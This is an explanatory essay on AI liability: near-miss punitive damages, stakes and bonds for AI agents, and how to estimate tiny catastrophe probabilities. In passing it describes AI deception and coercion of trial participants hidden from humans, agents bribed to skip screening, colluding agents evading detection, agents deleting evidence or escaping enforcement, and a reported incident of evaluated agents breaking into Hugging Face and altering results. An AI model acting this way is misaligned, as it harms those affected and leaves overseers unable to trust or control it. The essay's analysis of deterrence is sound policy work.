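Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from the humans involved. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, so the expected harm was $2 billion. Each participant would receive an equal share of that, $20 million, in punitive damages, as well as $100,000 in compensation.

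The $2 billion total is the right amount only if the developer was certain to face a lawsuit of this kind. If the chance was 5%, the developer expected to pay $100 million for imposing $2 billion of expected harm, and the award should have been $40 billion. With a catastrophe probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 0.2%, the same reasoning gives:

(1/1,000 × $1 trillion) / 0.05 = $20 billion

Weil's general formula allows for this adjustment. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with those used elsewhere, the punitive damages D for one plaintiff are:

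D = N × (c/C) × (e/E)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, which is pL here.
- c is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- C is the total compensation that the developer could have expected to owe, given its actions.
- e is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how closely the two move together.
- E is the average elasticity across all the injuries that the system might cause.

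If a near miss has a 5% chance of happening and would cause $10 million in injuries, C is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. When all the injuries have the same elasticity, the plaintiffs together receive N × $10 million / $500,000, which is 20 times N, or $20 billion. This equals pL/t. If the court instead used the $10 million of actual harm as C, the award would be only $1 billion. The clinical trial example takes this shortcut of using actual harm for C.

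The elasticities account for the requirement that the trigger and the catastrophe become less likely together. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Suppose half of a developer's expected compensation is for cases where its system deceives people, with an elasticity of 1, and half is for cases where it misreads medical records, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, and out of $1 billion in expected punitive damages, about $833 million would come from the deception cases and $167 million from the misread records. The developer would therefore gain more from fixing the deception, which is more closely related to a catastrophe.

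Developers might still learn to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, they could train a system never to deceive patients but leave it willing to deceive its operators when much more was at stake. Weil acknowledges this danger in the AXRP interview. If the award stayed at $20 billion, a developer that halved the chance of a near miss would save $500 million even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. In principle, a court could notice that near misses had become rarer and double the award to $40 billion.

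But a developer with $10 billion could not pay either award in full. Its expected payment would be $500 million if the chance of a near miss was 5% and $250 million if it was 2.5%, so hiding the problem would be profitable after all. A developer that prevented every small incident would never face an award. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, which would raise the amount a court could collect, but says existing policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion.

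Large awards could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have reasons not to test dangerous products, because the results can help plaintiffs prove that a product caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk. With near-miss damages, an internal risk estimate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000 might multiply the award by ten. Weil would base the award on what a developer knew or should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But a court may find it hard to say what tests would have revealed if nobody ran them. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly.

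Some catastrophes might come without warning. A system capable of causing one might behave well until it could succeed, or a terrorist might use it in a single attack. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) accepts that near-miss damages won't affect developers' behaviour if they expect no near misses. Weil replies in the interview that the scheme can work without any incidents, provided developers think one is likely before a catastrophe. Some systems might plausibly reveal their faults early, because they have narrow goals or try to seize power too soon, but nobody knows how common such failures would be. If the chance of a near miss before a $1 trillion catastrophe were only 1%, the right award at a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be $100 billion.

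A near miss also doesn't help if a court can't act on it. A foreign developer may have no assets that the court can reach, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. If nobody is hurt, there may be no plaintiff. A risk fee doesn't require a plaintiff, since the developer pays it whether or not anything goes wrong.

American courts would also have to change their approach to punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example the multiple is 200, and a $20 billion award for $10 million of injuries would be 2,000 times the compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. That principle would cover a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe.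 But Weil says courts didn't adopt it, and he doubts they will adopt near-miss damages either.

Legislation is more promising because a state can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute, though constitutional limits might still apply. The state could also announce the rules before the first case, so developers would know what to expect. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that legislators could divert part of the damages to an AI safety fund. This would leave the developer's incentive unchanged and give people less reason to provoke an incident in the hope of a huge award.

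How often plaintiffs win depends on what they have to prove. Weil wants strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, because victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can already treat the release of an unreasonably dangerous product as negligent, and proposes letting juries infer negligence when an AI model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. Either change would make lawsuits more likely to succeed, and so reduce the award needed for deterrence. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also make successful lawsuits more likely. It combines strict liability with a ban on forced arbitration and liability waivers, and gives victims six years to sue after they discover an injury.

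Finally, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil answers that regulators face the same problem with less evidence, because they must decide before the system has failed. Jurors could hear experts from both sides, and they would not need to be accurate in every case. If they were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, developers would still expect to pay about the right amount.

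This defence works only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $8 billion, but juries award $16 billion half the time and nothing the other half. The average award is correct, but a developer with $10 billion can pay only that much of the larger award. It therefore expects to pay $5 billion instead of $8 billion, which deters it too little.

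## Does the reasoning hold when an AI agent posts the stake?

The stake needed to deter an AI agent from breaking an agreement depends on how much the agent would gain and how likely it is to be caught. The expected harm to other people doesn't affect the stake needed, so a stake equal to that harm could be far too small or far too large.

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by making payments, changing databases or hiring other agents. The agent here would break its promise on purpose, whereas the developer in the earlier sections didn't want a catastrophe and only had to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

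### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent runs a business that makes DNA to order, and has agreed to screen every order for dangerous sequences. A customer offers it $5 million to skip the check. Let g be the agent's gain from breaking the agreement, and let q be the probability that someone catches it and collects the stake. If nobody catches the agent, it keeps g. If someone does, it loses both the gain and its stake S. On average, breaking the agreement earns it:

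(1 − q)g − qS

An agent that cares only about its average earnings has no reason to break the agreement if this is zero or less, which means:

S ≥ g(1 − q)/q

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) derives the same condition for companies that might lie about goods in a supply chain. If an agent would gain $5 million by misbehaving undetected and has a one-half chance of being caught, its stake must be at least $5 million. With that minimum stake, the agent would be as likely to lose $5 million as to gain it.

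The condition doesn't depend on p or L. If the unscreened order has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion pandemic, the expected harm is $1 million. With a $1 million stake, the agent would still earn $2 million on average by taking the bribe. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million, and a stake of that size would be 20 times the $5 million needed. At a carrying cost of 8%, the $100 million stake would cost $8 million a year instead of $400,000.

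In the previous section, the penalty for skipping a safety test was the added harm divided by the chance of detection, which puts a price on the breach. The condition here gives the smallest stake that makes the breach unprofitable, so whoever sets the stake has to estimate g instead of p. Estimating g may be fairly easy if the agent can only steal money it handles.

A caught agent may also keep its gain. Cochinescu notes that by the time anyone proves a fraud, the counterfeit part may be in place and the payment complete. The stake must then be at least g/q, which is g more than if a caught agent lost its gain. The table shows both minimum stakes for a gain of $5 million.

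| Chance of detection (q) | Stake if a caught agent loses its gain | Stake if it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.56 million | $5.56 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $45 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $495 million | $500 million |

Most agents could cheat in more than one way, and a less profitable way can be harder to deter. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) therefore divides the gain from each kind of cheating by how detectable it is, and uses the largest result. Deterring a $5 million fraud with a 50% chance of detection requires a stake of $5 million, but deterring a $1 million fraud with a 5% chance requires $19 million.

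### Staking and slashing

Some blockchains already rely on a version of this condition. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. In a *proof-of-stake* blockchain, the operators of those computers, called validators, must lock up some of the blockchain's currency before they can help confirm transactions. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the record, the signatures prove that it cheated, and the software can automatically confiscate its stake without a court, which is called *slashing*.

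The stake must be large enough that an attack costs more than it earns. *STAKESURE* (2024) calls the least an attacker must lose the cost-of-corruption, and the most it can extract the profit-from-corruption. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) describes a common design in which attackers who make the record contradict itself lose at least a third of the total stake. If validators have staked $60 billion, such an attack would cost at least $20 billion, and the system counts as secure if the attackers would earn less than that.

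This is the condition for an agent that keeps its gain, with the chance of detection set at 100%. It also leaves out harm to other people. If an attack would earn the attacker $5 billion and destroy $100 billion of other people's savings, the system would still count as secure. Leaving out that harm is reasonable if every attacker wants money, but not if a hostile government wants to do damage.

### Proposals for AI agents

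Several recent proposals apply staking to AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent should deposit a bond before it accepts a high-consequence task, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a customer who disputes an agent's work must post a bond that matches the agent's stake, and a panel of human experts or AI agents can settle the dispute. *ERC-8210*, a draft technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would let an agent lock up its own capital as a guarantee for a particular job, since a refund of the fee may not cover what the customer loses if the job fails.

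*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) calculates how large such stakes would have to be. In its main example, three agents do the same task and software compares the results, which gives an estimated 80.5% chance of catching a cheat. An agent that could steal the full value of a $100,000 task would have to stake $376,259. The figure is high because a caught agent keeps its gain and forfeits only a third of its stake. If it forfeited the whole stake, about $124,000 would be enough, and if it also lost its gain, about $24,000.

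Locking up $376,259 for a day costs about $103 if capital costs 10% a year, so honest agents would need to earn at least that much more. The stakes in the AgentCity prototype are far smaller. The smallest is worth 38 cents, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that it would deter only an agent that stood to gain less than about 10 cents.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) instead sets the stake as a share of the money an agent handles. Suppose an agent could steal everything entrusted to it, earns a 2% fee for honest work, and has a carrying cost of 1%. If it would certainly forfeit the stake if it stole, and didn't care about future business, the paper's formula requires a stake of about 99% of the money it handles. An agent that values its reputation could post less, but a good reputation also attracts more money to steal.

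Other proposals base the stake on what victims would receive. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's provider makes promises that software can check, such as that the agent will email only people on a list. In the paper's example, the provider deposits 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), and a user who proves a breach receives 0.1 ether. The deposit covers ten payouts, and later claims must wait for more money. If the same fault affected a thousand users at once, most would have to wait.

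Their tests also give a rough estimate of q. The system detected 63.6% of the runs in which agents broke a rule, and 79.8% when the agents' software kept better records. At the lower rate, if a caught agent also loses its gain from the breach, the stake would have to be 57% of that gain. But the system also wrongly reported a breach in 6.7% of cases. If honest agents lost their stakes that often, honesty would pay less, and the necessary stake would rise to 64% of the gain. These rates assume that a user makes a claim, and an agent that tried to hide its breach might be caught less often.

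*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a scheme that requires a bond covering the largest payout a contract allows. This means posting the full loss, which is affordable because the scheme includes only harms with a known ceiling, such as the cost of restoring a deleted database. In the paper's tests, the scheme reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points, and an ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well. The scheme excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and unlimited harm, so it would not cover an AI catastrophe.

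### What can break the condition

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever decides to break the agreement also loses the stake. In the system that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues describe, the provider loses the deposit and the agent loses nothing. The deposit could still stop a provider from telling its agent to cheat, because the provider would be risking its own money for its own gain. But if the agent cheats against the provider's wishes, the agent gets the gain while the provider loses the deposit.

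The provider is then in the same position as a developer that has posted a deposit against an accident. It can choose how carefully to train and supervise the agent, but not whether the agent cheats. The right stake to encourage that care is pL/t, as in the previous section.

It may also be hard to hold owners responsible. Gatta and colleagues note that the owner of a misbehaving agent may be able to abandon its online identity and easily start again under a new one. A stake posted in advance helps because the owner can't take it to the new identity. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and tie each agent's digital identity to the verified legal identity of its owner.

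Even an agent with its own money might not mind losing it. Let u be the value that the agent places on breaking the agreement, and let m be the value it places on a dollar, in the same units. The gain in dollars is then u/m, and the condition becomes:

S ≥ (u/m) × (1 − q)/q

As m approaches zero, the necessary stake grows without limit. If m is zero, no stake works, however likely detection is.

This could be a problem with real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The threat of losing a deposit may not have mattered to them. Many goals are easier to achieve with money, so some agents might still want to keep a stake, but it isn't safe to assume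 that they value it as a company would. The tests by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues measured how often their system detected breaches, not whether agents behaved better with money at risk.

The condition also fails if a successful defection lets the agent escape enforcement. An agent might delete the evidence, take control of the account that holds its stake, or become too powerful for any court to punish. If the escape is certain to work, q is zero and no finite stake is large enough. Ruan and Zhang reach the same conclusion about attacks that their system can't detect, and recommend other defences, such as limits on how fast agents can act. In their three-agent example, two colluding agents can outvote the third and reduce the chance of detection to zero.

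If the attempt might fail, a finite stake could deter the agent, but it could have to be extremely large. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of seizing control of assets worth $1 trillion, and loses its stake only if it fails. Because it has only a 1% chance of losing the stake, the stake would have to be $99 trillion for the expected loss to match the expected gain.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) study a version of this escape on blockchains in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*. They imagine three equal groups of validators, one of them dishonest. While messages between the two honest groups are delayed, the dishonest group helps each of them confirm different transactions. The dishonest validators then sell their stakes and leave before the honest groups can compare records. Budish and colleagues prove that no system can guarantee punishment of attackers who hold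 a third or more of the stake if message delays have no known limit. With a known limit, punishment can work against attackers who hold less than two-thirds. These results help explain why Ethereum makes validators wait a long time to withdraw a stake.

An AI agent's stake should likewise stay locked until investigators have had time to find a breach, but a delay won't help if the agent can change the evidence. According to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, METR found that agents had altered the results of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face attack. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record after every action, so later changes are detectable. If the provider can't produce a matching record within three days of a claim, the user wins. The system protects the evidence only if the agent can't tamper with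 the recording software, which Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues assume.

### What a charge on the owner can still do

A risk fee equal to expected harm can still influence the agent's owner, who pays it before the agent acts. The fee works even if the agent doesn't care about money or could escape punishment.

Like a developer, the owner would pay a lower fee if the assessor could see that it had reduced the risk, for example by having a person approve every unusual order. The owner would also stop using an agent that earned less than the fee. An insurer could create similar incentives by basing premiums on safeguards and evaluation scores, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

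The fee doesn't change the agent's goals, but it gives the owner a reason to limit what the agent can do. Those limits can also reduce the stake needed to deter it. If the agent in the DNA example could receive no more than $100,000 without human approval, its gain from the bribe would fall from $5 million to $100,000, and so would the stake needed at a one-half chance of detection. If no stake can deter an agent, the owner can only restrict its access or not use it, and the fee makes both options more attractive.

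## How does error in a tiny probability change the stake?

An error in the estimated probability of a catastrophe changes a stake based on expected harm by the same factor. If the estimate is ten times too low, the stake is also ten times too low, even if the error is small in absolute terms.

Suppose the true probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but a regulator estimates it at 1 in 10,000. The estimate is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it reduces the risk fee from $1 billion to $100 million.

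A near-miss award of pL/t is more sensitive to error, because it depends on two estimates. If the court's figure for p is ten times too low and its figure for t is ten times too high, the award is a hundred times too small. One advantage of a deposit equal to the full loss is that it doesn't depend on p, although nobody can afford one.

### What a clean record can show

The obvious way to estimate a probability is to count how often the event has happened. If a catastrophe has a probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. By the usual 95% standard, a clean record rules out a value of p only if that value would have made the record less than 5% likely. That happens when pn is greater than about 3, so the record supports only the claim that:

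p < 3/n

A hundred trials without a catastrophe support an upper limit of 3% on its probability. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such trials, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

If 20 frontier developers had each operated for five years without a catastrophe, those 100 developer-years would be consistent with a risk of up to 3% a year per developer. For a $1 trillion loss, each developer's expected harm could then be from zero to $30 billion a year. The same 20 developers would need 150 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit on risk down to 0.1% a year. The developer-years also have to be comparable, and a record built up with weaker systems is little evidence of the risk from a much more capable one.

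### Mean and median

An assessor who is unsure about p should base the fee on the mean of the possible values. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 1 in 200, which gives a fee of about $5 billion for a $1 trillion loss. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000, which would give a fee of only $1 billion. If fees were based on that midpoint, a thousand developers in this position would cause about $5 trillion of harm on average and pay only $1 trillion.

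The gap can be much wider when the uncertainty is spread over a continuous range. A common assumption is that p is *lognormally distributed*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of p. Then:

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the median. σ is then about 2.3, and the mean is about 14 times the median. With a median of 1 in 100,000 and a $1 trillion loss, the fee should be about $142 million, rather than the $10 million calculated from the median.

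*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives a similar ratio for real estimates. For a group of known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and biological weapons, the weighted arithmetic mean of the extinction probabilities is 0.00539%. The geometric mean, which equals the median if the distribution is lognormal, is 0.000365%, about 15 times lower.

The lognormal formula fails when p could be close to 1, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit and so allows probabilities above 1. A median of 10% would give an impossible mean of 142%. A median of 1% gives a mean of 14%, but more than half of that comes from values above 100%. Capping those values at 100% lowers the mean to about 8%.

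People who combine expert forecasts often prefer the median or the geometric mean because a few extreme answers can't distort it. For this reason, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the median of the estimates experts give before they discuss and revise them. The concern is legitimate. If 999 experts answered 1 in a million and one answered 10%, the mean would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what almost everyone thought. A regulator would have to decide whether the one expert saw something the others missed. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this expert is right, the mean is the right basis for the fee.

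### When the risk model is wrong

Very low estimates usually come from a calculation, and the calculation may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is:

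P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. For the death of everyone now alive, a loss of $82 quadrillion, the fee rises from $82 million to $82 billion.

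Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

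Almost any correction for a flaw in the argument raises the estimate, because the true risk can be only slightly lower than the report's figure of 1 in a billion but could be much higher. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the risk would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times that figure.

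The argument is convincing, but it leaves a regulator in an awkward position, because only $82 million of the $82 billion fee comes from the calculation and the rest comes from two guesses. If both guesses were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $8.2 trillion. Calculating a lower probability, however, would hardly reduce the $82 billion fee. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. With the same two guesses, the fee for a risk that small would still be $82 billion.

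Model error also changes which work lowers the fee most. In the example, halving the calculated risk would save a developer $41 million, or 0.05% of its fee. Paying outsiders to check the argument would save it $41 billion if the check halved the chance of a flaw.

A second, independent argument for safety would lower the fee even more. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 when both were flawed and 1 in a billion otherwise, the fee would fall to about $164 million. However, safety arguments for AI systems would rarely be this independent, because many assume that a system behaves in use as it did in tests.

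### The collider debate

Physicists faced these problems in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was about to begin smashing gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it could produce a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, the controversy seems to have begun when a physicist tried to calm a separate fear about black holes.

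Nobody could test the collider thousands of times, so physicists estimated the risk using evidence from similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and Busza and colleagues (1999) derived upper limits on the risk from this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. In the revised version, the limits for the collider's planned ten-year life range from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on how cautious the assumptions are. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used the observed rate of exploding stars to obtain a main limit of 2 in 100 million. They concluded that the collider was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

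Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the 6 billion people then alive. The limit of 2 in 100 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the limit of 1 in 100,000 up to 60,000. Kent argues that nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so these limits alone can't show that the risk was acceptable. This multiplication is the ordinary way to calculate expected harm, although De Rújula called it absurd. At $10 million a life, the published limits correspond to fees of between $1.2 billion and $600 billion for the same machine.

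Several of the scientists' reassurances were wrong. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they later withdrew. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit, running it for that long would more likely than not destroy the Earth.

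Kent later added that the lunar limits were weaker than they looked, because the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving even if the risk had been as high as the limits allowed. Using the 95% confidence level behind the 3/n rule would make the limits about three times higher.

Kent thought the acceptable risk was far lower than any of these limits. British radiation rules capped the risk of killing about five people at 1 in a million a year. Applied to the whole population, the same standard would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Some people at the laboratories preferred to compare the collider's risk with the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

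However, the limits were only upper bounds on the risk, and Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero. Busza and colleagues found the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets convincing even without evidence from the Moon. If the fee had been based on the upper limit, the laboratory could therefore have owed hundreds of billions of dollars for a danger that didn't exist.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the expected cost of a strangelet disaster at $60 million a year. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of the disaster each year. That probability is 50 times the main limit from Dar and colleagues but a tenth of the weakest lunar limit. The $600 trillion is low, because it values each person then alive at $100,000. At $10 million each, the expected cost would be $6 billion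 a year.

The collider's safety case contained a flaw. According to Ord and colleagues, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, but the collider had already been running for five years on the faulty argument. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in the calculation by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the risk the calculation was meant to estimate.

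The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it combined several arguments. One showed that any black holes the collider produced should evaporate. Another showed that they should be harmless even if they didn't, since cosmic rays would otherwise have destroyed certain dense stars long ago. Ord and colleagues thought even this was not enough by itself. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such a precise claim.

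### Published estimates for AI

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are matters of judgement, because AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A fee based on Yampolskiy's estimate would be about 10,000 times a fee based on LeCun's.

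Surveys narrow the range but don't remove the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as likely as the median superforecaster did. For a catastrophe by 2030, the experts' median was 0.35% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%, a 35-fold gap. The institute later checked 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*), so their records give a regulator no reason to prefer either.

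The newest surveys cover different events and periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June 2026 to consider either slow or rapid progress in AI by 2030. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean and median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question.

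| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
| Subject experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 12% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
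| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Experts in the MIT study, 2026 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
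| 241 AI models, 2026 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given | 10% |

In the 2023 survey, a fee based on the mean would be more than three times a fee based on the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%, so the wording doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The choice of average also matters in small groups. Six forecasters from the group Samotsvety (2024) gave probabilities between 1% and 40% for an AI disaster. The group published the geometric mean, 9.7%, while the arithmetic mean is 17.3%.

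The AI models' answers are weak additional evidence because the models learned from text that includes the human debate. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be.

Near-term estimates also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. For a catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median expert in the 2026 survey gave a probability of 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. At $10 million a life, killing a tenth of humanity is a loss of $8.2 quadrillion, so the expected harm is about $6.6 trillion if progress is slow and $82 trillion if it is rapid. These figures cover the whole industry. One developer's fee would have to reflect the risk its own work adds, which none of these surveys measured.

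Experts agree more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper on the MIT study, found that disagreement about severity was widest at the catastrophic end, and was greater for dangers with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, than for cybercrime, which has one.

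Most of these probabilities are not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point in reply to Pascal's mugging, the objection that anyone could demand huge sacrifices by inventing a terrible enough disaster with a tiny probability. The reply works for estimates of 5% or 10% for the whole industry, but it is less relevant to one developer's fee for one year, which could depend on a probability thousands of times smaller.

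### When the loss is uncertain too

The size of the loss is also uncertain, and here too the worst possibilities can dominate the mean. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. A catastrophe would most likely do $1 trillion of harm, but it would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. The mean loss is about $821 trillion, so the fee should be $821 billion instead of $1 billion. Almost all of that fee is for an outcome with an overall probability of 1 in 100,000.

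*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that the expected loss from some catastrophes may be infinite, because the distribution of losses may have a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as the loss grows. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing at least $1 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing at least $10 trillion, and so on without end. Each tenfold step adds the same $2.3 billion to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit.

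Nobody has observed the worst outcomes, so researchers have to use a limited record of milder ones to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Weitzman argues that uncertainty about this spread produces fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than they would be if the spread were known. For climate change, his admittedly crude estimates were a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. People also value each remaining dollar more as they become poorer, so the expected loss of welfare can be infinite even if the expected loss of dollars is not.

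Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that fat tails alone are not enough. In a simplified version of the model, the probability density of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. A second number, α, measures aversion to risk and is greater than 1. Expected welfare is finite only if:

k + 2 − α > 0

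With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the expected loss is finite. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, it is infinite.

Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit, and real societies don't behave like that. An infinite expected loss also doesn't show which policy is best, since a policy may be unable to prevent the worst outcomes. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution did not appear fat enough for Weitzman's result.

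The evidence for the theorem remains mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested it with three climate models. Two did not support it, and the third did only at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future. They also analyzed many published estimates and could not rule the theorem out.

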